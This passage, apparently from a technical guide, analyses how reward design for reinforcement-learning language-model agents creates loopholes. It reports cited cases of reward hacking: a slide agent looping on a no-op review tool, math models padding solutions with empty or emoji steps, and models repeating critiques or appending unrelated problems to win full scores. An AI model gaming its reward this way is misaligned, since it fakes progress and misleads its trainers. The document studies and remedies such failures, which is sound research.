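1. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0.
2. Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
3. Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 is a loop, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

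Therefore F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), the change in the potential h. The theorem covers undiscounted rewards that depend only on progress before and after a step, and loops with exactly zero gain. The earlier loop test also allows loops with negative gain, such as those created by a penalty on every step.

Rewarding the current level of progress fails this test, because an agent that has made some progress earns more by standing still. Chen and colleagues work out when this makes an unfinished task worth more than a finished one. Let α be the answer's share of the potential, and compare two episodes of T steps:

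- The agent verifies everything except the answer on the first step, then never answers. Its total is T(1 − α).
- The agent progresses at a constant rate and finishes on the last step. Its total is (T + 1)/2.

The unfinished episode has the higher total if α is below 1/2 and T is greater than 1/(1 − 2α). With ten equal subgoals, α is 0.1, so two steps are enough. With 16 steps, the total is 14.4 for the unfinished episode and 8.5 for the finished one. If the agent were rewarded for changes in progress instead, the totals would be 0.9 for the unfinished episode and 1 for the finished one.

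Both episodes have the same length, so this corollary is about unfinished work. But if answering ends the episode, rewarding the current level of progress at each step also rewards longer episodes. An agent that has finished everything except the answer after one step earns a total of 1.9 if it answers on step 2 and 14.5 if it waits until step 16.

Rewarding changes also limits the effect of checker errors. If the measured potential is never wrong by more than ε, the total reward is wrong by at most 2ε, because errors at the steps between the first and last cancel. If the starting potential is exact, the limit is ε. If the agent is instead rewarded for its current level on every step, the errors can add up to Tε over T steps. With ε = 0.05 and 16 steps, the limits are 0.1 for rewarding changes and 0.8 for rewarding levels. Chen and colleagues calculate this for fixed, recorded episodes. In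 training, an agent may seek out states that the checker overrates, where the errors could be larger than in the recordings. The 2ε limit also excludes mistakes in the error penalties, which don't cancel.

They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each reward and measured how often it completed every subgoal. A third version of the reward had only the penalties for errors.

| Reward for progress | Main test (500 episodes) | Held-out test (200 episodes) |
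|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Current level on every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

On the main test, rewarding changes in progress beat rewarding the current level by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6. The interval accounts for variation from the choice of test episodes but not for differences between training runs. Rewarding changes also did better on the held-out test, but by only seven episodes. Rewarding the current level did slightly worse than giving no reward for progress. This is moderately good evidence that rewarding changes works better for this kind of agent.

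The experiment can't show that rewarding the current level makes episodes longer. Chen and colleagues don't report episode lengths for that version, and they limited the 3-billion-parameter model to 16 actions per episode in training. Their method also updates each action using its immediate reward, and uses the total return only to choose which groups of attempts to train on. An agent therefore gets little credit for rewards it collects later by prolonging the episode.

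The lower scores may have a simpler cause. An action that changes nothing earns zero under the first reward, and the method ignores it. Under the other, it earns the current potential, so training would reinforce useless actions whenever the agent had already made some progress.

A larger, 7-billion-parameter model took slightly fewer actions after training on changes in progress (15.0 on average, down from 15.8) and completed 60.0% of tasks, up from 46.5%. This suggests that the reward didn't cause padding, but there is no matching figure for a model of that size trained on the current level.

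### Check what the other terms add

The guarantee covers only the potential difference, so a designer needs to check any other terms in the reward separately. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a language model to make slide presentations using 14 tools, with at most 35 turns. Each step earned

(new quality − old quality) + action term

The quality score ranges from 0 to 1. The action term is +0.01 for a successful call, +0.1 for successfully finalizing the presentation, and −0.02 for a failed call. They write that this is potential-based shaping, with quality as the potential, and therefore preserves the optimal policy.

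That claim is wrong, because the action term isn't a change in potential. The review_deck tool reports on the slides without changing them, and it always succeeds. Each call earns 0.01 and leaves the quality the same, so calling it repeatedly is a loop with positive gain.

The quality term doesn't fit the theorem either. Shaping is supposed to be added to a separate task reward, and here there isn't one. If the potential were zero at the end, as the theorem requires, the quality changes would add up to zero for an agent that starts with no slides, leaving only the action terms. The reward encourages good slides because the agent keeps the final potential.

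After 200 updates in the training run, the model finished 95.8% of its presentations, with an average quality of 0.724. After 300 updates, it took two useful actions and then called review_deck for the other 33 turns. After 1,000, it called review_deck on all 35 turns, made no slides and collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 in reward.

The best policy under this reward, however, is to make good slides, review them until turn 34 and finalize on turn 35. A presentation with a quality of 0.72, finished in 22 turns without a failed call, earns about 0.72 + 21 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 1.03. Adding 13 useless reviews before finalizing raises this to 1.16. The reward therefore favors longer episodes, but that alone can't explain why the model stopped making slides.

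Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus of 0.01, the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and having only two attempts per GRPO group. With two attempts, GRPO converts any difference in reward into +1 for the attempt with the higher reward and −1 for the other, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a large improvement in quality.

The penalties for failure may have mattered more than the bonus. In training, a failed call scored −1 and output that the software couldn't read scored −2. The average training reward rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1 as the model collapsed, and it never went above zero. A model that calls only review_deck avoids these penalties, whereas one that tries to write slides sometimes fails. The run is therefore clear evidence that the model settled on a safe, useless action, but weaker evidence that the 0.01 bonus caused it.

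Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam recommend either penalizing each use of a tool that only reports information or reducing its reward with each use. The arithmetic supports the penalty. A penalty of 0.01 cancels the bonus for an extra review, and a slightly larger one makes the review lower the return. If the bonus shrinks with each use but stays positive, every extra review still adds to the return.

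## Set the zero point of a learned reward

A designer who writes a reward by hand knows whether a useless step earns 0.1, nothing or −0.01. If the reward comes from a model trained on human judgements or expert demonstrations, the data often don't determine this value. A small error in either direction can then change whether long or short episodes earn more, so the designer has to choose the zero point deliberately.

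### Comparisons can leave the offset open

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better one. A neural network then learned step rewards that explained these choices, using the formula

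P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. This probability depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. Adding an offset c to every step changes the difference by c(k₁ − k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of steps in the clips. If the clips are equally long, the offset cancels. A model that gives useless steps 0.3 therefore fits the choices exactly as well as one that gives them −0.3, as long as all its other rewards are 0.6 lower too.

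This offset matters only if episodes can differ in length. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, since the comparisons didn't determine their zero point. They also removed all variable-length episodes. Their robot tasks normally ended when the robot fell over, so they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In Atari games, they hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. They were mainly concerned that the rule for ending an episode reveals information about the task.

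The developers of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and copying experts, explain how much the end of an episode can reveal about the task. In MountainCar, an episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, and in CartPole, it ends when the pole falls. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, so one that happens to produce the right sign may look better than it is. By default, the library stops with an error if someone trains its preference-based or adversarial methods on episodes of varying length.

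Fixed-length episodes work well for comparing algorithms, but many agents need to be able to finish. For those agents, the designer can collect comparisons that reveal the offset. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step. Some of these comparisons are between a single step and no step at all, and people should choose the step more than half the time exactly when its reward is positive. The proof assumes unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the formula exactly.

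Knox and colleagues prove that summed rewards may fail to recover the right policies when episodes can differ in length. They also find that removing clips in which the episode ends early does severe damage. Such a clip has fewer real steps, followed by zeros, so the offset no longer cancels.

A designer could build similar pairs of clips for the question-answering agent. In one clip the agent submits its answer, and in the other it repeats an earlier search and then submits the same answer. If people choose the second clip 45% of the time, the formula gives the extra search a reward of ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.2.

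### Human trainers reward more than they punish

Trainers who give rewards directly do set a zero point, but they tend to be generous. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive reward than negative, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. The exception gave equal amounts.

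Knox and Stone predicted that generous rewards would create loops with net positive reward, which they called "positive circuits". They predicted that agents that value future reward highly would then avoid the goal.

They first tested this with models of the 19 car trainers' rewards. They trained new agents on each model for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, using discount factors from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 agents had the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Under every model, agents earned more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though the γ = 1 agents no longer reached the goal. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles. But the trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently.

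Knox and Stone removed this doubt with a second experiment, in which people recruited online trained an agent live in a maze of 30 cells. The goal was 19 moves from the start. Trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. Each agent used one of five discount factors, and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps.

Success fell as the discount factor γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with positive gain. At each γ, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than the agents that did.

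Many trainers seem to have adapted, since most punished more than they rewarded when γ was 0.99 or 1. But half of all the trainers who gave mostly negative reward created a loop with positive gain, so a negative average is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Setting γ = 0 avoids the problem, but the trainer then has to teach every move. Knox and Stone rejected making every reward negative, because the designer would need to know in advance that every ending is a success. They preferred to remove the ending by sending the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, so that it could keep collecting reward and lost nothing by finishing.

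In a new experiment with 20 to 23 trainers per group, success rates were about the same at every γ below 1, but the agents with γ = 0.99 seemed to learn more about where the goal was. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower γ.

This worked well only when the agent could recalculate the value of every cell many times per move. An agent that mostly updated nearby cells took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70. Knox and Stone suspect that positive rewards made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, which started with a value of zero. An offset can therefore slow learning even in a task where it doesn't change the best policy.

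### Imitation rewards can have a built-in sign

GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, can use step scores that are always positive or always negative. Both are computed from D, the probability that a step came from the expert, as estimated by a network called the *discriminator*. The positive score, −log(1 − D), tends to make episodes too long (*survival bias*), and the negative score, log D, tends to make them end too early (*termination bias*).

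*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with an expert that goes from A to B and then to the goal, and an agent that returns from B to A once before finishing the same route. A perfectly trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for moving from A to B, 2/3 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With natural logarithms, the positive rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, because going back lets the agent collect the reward for moving from A to B again.

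The sign of a constant reward can produce much of the desired behavior by itself. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so every step earned 0.69 whatever the agent did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without demonstrations. A negative reward can be equally helpful in other tasks. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a constant reward of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 was enough for an agent to reach the goal every time in an empty room.

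Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for having finished, instead of leaving it at zero. They add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator score it like any other state. An offset c then adds

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

The first term comes from the T steps of the episode and the second from the absorbing state. The sum doesn't depend on T, so the offset no longer favors long or short episodes.

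The experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With the positive reward and no learned reward for finishing, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. With the full method, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

A single absorbing state may not be enough if an episode can end in either success or failure. *Addressing reward bias* compares the options in five small environments. In the first two, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, the episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it hasn't opened the red one first, and DistShift can end with the agent in lava.

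| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant log 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With a learned absorbing state, the agent succeeded in GoToDoor about as often as if it had picked a door at random, as we would expect if it had learned that finishing is good but not which ending is right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment used a modified version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method and only three training runs. A designer could try giving successful and failed endings separate absorbing states.

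The last reward in the table did best. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero when the discriminator can't distinguish the agent from the expert. But its average depends on how good the agent is. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained agent, so most rewards are negative at first and the agent often learns to end the episode early.

### Probabilities and their logarithms have opposite signs

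Process reward models raise the same problem. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines a step's correctness score as a number from 0 to 1, so it is never negative. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the process reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, so it is never positive.

Suppose a model gives every step a 0.9 chance of being correct. If we add these probabilities, five steps earn 4.5 and ten earn 9, so the total favors longer solutions. If we add their logarithms instead, five steps earn −0.53 and ten earn −1.05, so the same step scores favor shorter solutions.

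*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the sum of these logarithms in its formula for the likelihood that the first error occurs at a given step. If a solution has 20 steps and each has a 0.98 chance of being correct given the steps before it, the chance that all are correct is 0.67. A lower score for a longer solution is therefore reasonable as an estimate of correctness, but as a training reward it also penalizes steps that the agent needs.

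Converting the probability to log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), gives a reward that can be positive or negative, like the last reward in the table. But it doesn't put useless steps at zero, because most useless steps are correct. Restating the question might get a probability of 0.98, which gives log-odds of +3.9.

Some models instead estimate the probability that the final answer will be right, given everything written so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's score this way. A useless step leaves this probability unchanged, so it scores 0.9 if the solution already had a 0.9 chance of success and 0.2 if it had a 0.2 chance. No single offset brings both scores to zero. Using the score as a potential, and rewarding only its change from the previous step, gives a useless step zero reward in both cases.

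### Measure useless steps and move the zero

For scores that aren't suitable as potentials, the designer can set the zero point by measurement:

1. Insert useless steps at different points in recorded episodes. The agent might repeat a search, reopen a file or restate the question.
2. Score these steps with the same transform as in training, and average the scores for each kind of useless step.
3. Set the reward after the end of an episode to zero. Then subtract the highest of these averages, plus a small margin, from every step score.
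4. Repeat the measurement during training, using the agent's latest episodes.

Subtracting the average score for all padding can still leave some kinds of padding with a positive reward, and the agent can choose those kinds. If repeated searches score 0.5 and restatements score 0.7, subtracting the average of 0.6 leaves a reward of 0.1 for every restatement.

Suppose the agent in the running example gets its step rewards from a model that scores useful calls at 0.80 and all kinds of useless calls at 0.62. With γ = 1, making 24 useless calls before submitting adds 14.9 to the return. If the designer subtracts 0.63 from each score, 0.01 more than a useless call earns, the same 24 calls lower the return by 0.24, while a useful call still earns 0.17. A much larger margin than 0.01 would make the agent give up on questions that need many calls.

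If the model has learned a score for the end state, the designer should compare the scores of useless steps with it, because only the difference affects which episode length is best. The designer can instead subtract the end state's score from every score, then check that useless steps are at zero or slightly below.

A more common method is to subtract the average reward under the current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this because raw scores from reward models have an arbitrary scale and offset. TRL, a library for training language models, has a similar option that penalizes a reward model whose average score isn't zero. Both are safe when the reward model scores each complete response once, because every response then gets the same offset.

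For step scores, the average is a poor zero point because it depends on the share of steps that are useful. If 80% of the calls in the example are useful, the average is 0.764, so a necessary call that scores only 0.70 on a hard question lowers the return. If the agent starts making only useless calls, the average falls to 0.62, and another useless call does not lower the return.

Cheng and colleagues describe a training run in which a similar correction went wrong. Their method subtracted the average process reward of the other responses in the group from each step's score, so when two responses had the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. If the average were 0.3, for example, a total of 1 would become 0.4 for a response with two steps and −0.5 for one with five. The model eventually wrote its whole solution as a single, extremely long step.

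### When one shift is not enough

Subtracting one constant from every step's score works only if useless steps score about the same on all tasks. Suppose they score 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, and the designer subtracts the average, 0.7. Each useless step then earns 0.2 on an easy task, so the agent adds more of them. On a hard task, each useless step loses 0.2, and necessary steps that get similar scores lose about as much, so the agent may give up early.

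The designer can measure a separate shift for each type of task. For more precision, the designer can score a useless step at the same point in the same episode and subtract that score from the actual step's score, but this roughly doubles the number of steps to score.

According to *CoLD* (2025), process reward models also tend to give higher scores to longer steps and to redundant phrasing. An agent could therefore learn to write useless steps that score well above the ones the designer measured. *CoLD* corrects the scores by subtracting a length penalty and a second network's estimate of how much the verbose style raised the score.

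Some rewards don't need a shift. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a step earns a positive reward only if it makes the model more confident in the correct answer than it was after any earlier step. Redundant steps earn no reward on both easy and hard tasks. The method requires a known correct answer for every training problem, and a step can raise the model's confidence without being sound reasoning.

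## Choose how step scores are combined

Setting the right zero point stops useless steps from adding to a sum of step scores, but a designer can combine the scores in other ways. The reward could be the average, lowest or last score, a sum with a cap, or a sum that the agent receives only for a right answer. The choice matters because a language model decides how to divide its work into steps, and most of these rules let it get a higher reward by dividing the same work differently.

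### Add, split and merge some steps

Suppose a solution has three steps, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the reward if the agent adds a harmless step that scores 0.95, adds a mediocre step that scores 0.6, splits the first step into two that score 0.9 each, or merges all three steps into one that scores 0.8, the same as the weakest of them.

| Rule | Original | Add 0.95 | Add 0.6 | Split first step | Merge all | Bounded at any length? |
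|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 3.55 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | No |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Sum, capped at 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Sum, if the answer is right | 2.6 | 3.55 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | No |

Adding up the step scores rewards the agent for every extra step, even a mediocre one. Requiring a right answer means failed episodes earn nothing, but the longest successful episodes still earn the most.

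With a mean, an extra step raises the reward only if it scores above the current average. Ten copies of the 0.95 step would raise the mean to 0.93, and more copies would bring it closer to 0.95. Splitting a step raises the mean if the step scores above average and lowers it if the step scores below, so the agent does best to split its safest steps and leave the doubtful ones whole.

Adding a step can never raise the minimum, but merging steps can if the merged step's score doesn't reflect the weak part. If the merged step scored 0.9, the minimum would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Random scoring errors also favor solutions with few steps. If each sound step has a 5% chance of mistakenly getting a low score, a ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

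If only the last step's score counts, the agent can raise its reward by adding an easy step at the end. This rule makes more sense for scorers that estimate the chance of final success, since an easy step doesn't change their estimate.

A cap limits what padding can earn, but it also removes the training signal once the agent reaches it. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the code for the top-ranked reward that its search found. The reward is 1 point for each non-blank line of thinking, up to 3 points, and −1 if there are none. The code doesn't check what the lines contain, and once every attempt has at least three, they all get the same reward.

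### What happens when the scores are summed

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems. A right answer earned 5, and each step also earned a score of at most 1 from a process reward model.

One problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Establish formula" (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93) without doing either. It then wrote steps that contained a single word or an emoji, and ended with a return of 146. The process reward model scored some of these steps low, giving "Step nothing" only 0.13, but 39 steps at 0.13 each still earn more than a right answer. A more accurate scorer therefore won't stop a sum from rewarding meaningless steps unless it gives them zero or less.

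Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.85, the three steps in the example get rewards of 0, −0.05 and 0, and the harmless fourth step also gets 0. However, this reward doesn't distinguish a good step from an excellent one. It also penalizes necessary steps that score below η, so the solution to a hard problem that needs many of them may have a very negative return.

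The second remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step earns only the outcome reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. The steps in the example earn 0.1, 0.8 and 0, for a total of 0.9. With the harmless step added, they earn 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, which also totals 0.9.

Delta subtracts the next step's score, whereas potential-based shaping subtracts the previous one. From any step before the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score plus the outcome reward, because all the later scores cancel. Padding therefore can't build up a large return. But an easy step that scores 0.98 gets 0.28 more credit than a necessary step that scores 0.70. If a right answer earns 5, the easy step has the higher expected return unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 5.6 percentage points.

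The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picked the most likely next token and when it sampled tokens at random. Before training, accuracy was 24.9% and 16.8%, respectively.

| Step reward, added to the outcome reward | Likeliest token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Scores (after 1 pass through the training data) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
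| Standardized scores (after 5 passes) | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Standardizing the scores only delayed the damage, since accuracy was still 29.7% after two passes.

This is strong evidence that the remedies prevent a collapse, but weaker evidence that the step scores are worth using at all. Across six models, adding Clip and Delta to the outcome reward raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points with random sampling. When the models always chose the most likely token, accuracy rose by less than 1 point on five models and fell on the sixth. Liu and colleagues also report that outcome rewards can work better than process rewards in this kind of training.

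Gao and colleagues also tested the rules on a correct solution to a word problem, padded with nonsense steps such as "Step done", copies of a middle step, or copies of the closing sentence, "The answer is: 110". Summing the scores strongly favored the first two kinds of padding, with or without a length penalty. Averaging the scores favored repeating the closing sentence once there were enough copies, presumably because that sentence scored above average.

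### Use the lowest score

When developers use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished solutions, they typically rank each solution by its lowest step score. A chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. Cheng and colleagues noticed that training used a sum instead, and designed a method called PURE to close this gap. For a solution with n steps, the return from step t is

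G = min(r_t, …, r_n)

up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it. In the example, the first two steps get a return of 0.8 and the third gets 0. The harmless fourth step also gets 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

The drawback of using the lowest step score as the return is that the agent learns little from the other steps. Nine excellent steps and one that scores 0.3 have the same return as ten steps that all score 0.3, and good work after the worst step gets no credit.

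PURE uses an approximation of the minimum. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so that low scores count most, and adds up the results. (T is a temperature here, not the number of steps.) With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues chose, the three scores in the example give 0.842, and adding the 0.95 step raises this to 0.855. So the approximation slightly rewards harmless padding, though less than the mean does. A lower temperature brings it closer to the true minimum, but in their test, average accuracy was 42.8% with T = 0.01 and 45.6% with T = 0.1.

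The two rules gave very different results in training. When step scores were summed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The table shows the best saved version from each run that didn't use a sum.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.3% |
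| PURE, step scores only | 49.3% |
| PURE, plus an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Runs with PURE also needed only about 30% as many updates as the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark, MATH-500.

The 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three averages are between 45% and 46%. The combined reward also scored highest on two other models, by 2 to 4 points, so it probably helps, but by less than the gap in the table.

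### Where the minimum fails

Without an outcome reward, PURE's step scores stopped being a good guide after about 270 updates, and the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. A polite sentence contains no mistakes, so it gets a high score, and if it is the whole response, that score is also the minimum. Cheng and colleagues think this is inevitable with current process reward models if there is no other reward. Adding the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

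Another run collapsed even with that outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues had doubled the weight of the step scores for a general 7-billion-parameter model. For 360 updates, only its wrong answers were highly repetitive or long enough to hit the length limit. Then some right answers became repetitive too, and the automatic check rewarded them because the final result was correct. Within five updates, the model's accuracy had collapsed.

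Cheng and colleagues tried giving highly repetitive correct answers a reward of 0. This didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words, which their repetition measure couldn't detect. Using the true minimum of the step scores wouldn't have prevented this either, because it neither rewards nor penalizes repeating a good step.

### Check what the baseline does to the step count

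Many training methods subtract a baseline, such as the group's average reward, before they update the model. This can reverse the effect of the rule. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average from every step, their model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. Their software started a new step at each blank line, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. They fixed this by spreading the baseline over the maximum number of tokens, which is the same for every response.

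The single-step solutions that *ScalePRM* reports came from a reward called Global Step-Reward. Each step earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, divided by the number of steps in the solution. A correct solution therefore earns a total of 1 regardless of length, so the reward appears not to favor shorter or longer solutions.

But the method then subtracts the average over all steps in the group. Suppose one correct solution has a single step that earns 1, and another has ten steps that earn 0.1 each. The average over the 11 steps is about 0.18, so after subtraction the short solution totals about 0.82 and the long one about −0.82. A designer should therefore test the combination rule after this subtraction, on the values used to update the model.

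### Averages reward small, safe steps

The step inflation in *ScalePRM* came from a reward that put 40% of its weight on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the scorer's final verdict. For example, after 80 updates, the model took 19 steps to find all number bases in which 17 divides 97. After 270 updates, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, including nine for conversions that had previously taken two.

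The incentive to add steps is small. If the scorer marks exactly one step wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, and the reward by only 0.011. However, GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. When every attempt gets the same verdict, that spread can be small enough for a difference of 0.011 to have a large effect.

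*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the mean with the minimum in otherwise identical training on medical questions. With the mean, the reward approached its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's. Accuracy rose above the untrained model's and stayed there when training used the minimum. The paper attributes the mean's failure to high-scoring steps diluting the bad ones, which let the model raise its reward without correcting its worst reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that the minimum is safer than the mean, though it covers only one kind of task.

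A designer can also let the scorer combine the step scores. In *ScalePRM*, the best scorer explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training on the verdict alone gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three benchmarks. The rule with the 40% step average did worst of the four that *ScalePRM* compared.

A model can exploit even a single verdict. Without strict formatting rules, the model learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it answered a question about a walk with 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The scorer gave this response the full reward of 1. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero while the training reward reached its maximum. Allowing only one final answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

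The best of the four rules, Selective Advantage, reached 44.0%. It starts from the verdict but doesn't penalize correct steps in a failed solution or reward wrong steps in a successful one. It doesn't add or average step scores, yet without a penalty on steps, solutions kept getting longer. *ScalePRM* attributes this to the scorer, which found few of the errors in very long solutions. The table of added and split steps assumes that the scorer is equally accurate at every length, so it is only a first check.

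### Pay for the steps only when the answer is right

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two responses to the same prompt and then choose the better one. Because there are only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

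They therefore added a process reward for critiques that matched a human's. A wrong choice earns 0, and a right choice earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critiques are similar enough to the human's main points.

Their first measure of similarity was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. This led the model to write far too many critiques. They switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the model's critiques that match the human's. But with longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

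Repetition can raise F1 even though F1 can't exceed 1. Suppose the human makes one point, and the model writes four critiques, one of which matches it. F1 is then 0.40, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the model repeats the matching critique four more times and the grader counts each copy, five of its eight critiques match and F1 rises to 0.77. The copies dilute the unmatched critiques, as they do when scores are averaged. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

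They also tested letting the model earn the bonus even when its choice is wrong. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 62.8%. They report 64.8% for the version that requires a correct choice, but the seven scores they list for it average 63.4%, so the requirement seems to have added only about 0.6 points. But without the requirement, the similarity to human critiques stalled or fell late in training.

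Under this requirement, step scores can't help when every attempt in a group fails, which is when an outcome reward most needs support. The requirement works better with a small, bounded bonus than with a sum of step scores. For example, a right answer could earn 1 plus half its lowest step score, while a wrong answer would earn nothing, however good its steps looked. Adding a harmless step would then not increase the reward. The agent could still gain by merging steps to hide a weak one, so the designer should decide where each step ends instead of relying on the model's line breaks.

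## Design turn rewards for language-model agents

When an agent works through tools, the software can detect immediately whether each call succeeded, so a reward for successful calls is easy to add. But there is often no limit on how many times the agent can collect that reward. A designer can reward progress instead, but needs a way to measure it. Some agents learn well enough from the outcome reward alone.

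### Start with a reward for each tool call

The customer-service agent in *SpeechGym* earns +0.1 for a successful call and −0.1 for a failed one. The bonus is ten times the break-even step reward of 0.01. An agent that is ready to settle the customer's problem can raise its remaining return from 1 to about 2.6 by first making 20 more calls that it knows will work.

As Fan and colleagues explain, tool calls run instantly and don't use up a turn of the conversation, so the agent can make several in a row before it speaks. The customer can't interrupt these calls, and only the 50-step limit stops them.

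The break-even step reward is lower still if the agent may fail, because it depends on the expected outcome reward. With a 24% chance of success, it is 0.0024. Fan and colleagues report a tool-error rate of 42% for the untrained model. If that share of calls fails, the average reward per call is 0.016, which is still above break-even.

By this arithmetic, longer episodes can earn more reward, but the trained agent showed no sign of padding. Fan and colleagues tested it on τ-Voice, a separate benchmark with different simulated customers and noisier audio. Its success rate rose from 24% before training to 53% after, while the average number of turns fell from 26 to 24 and tokens per task fell by 5%. The token count is the more useful check for padding because the agent could add calls without adding turns to the conversation.

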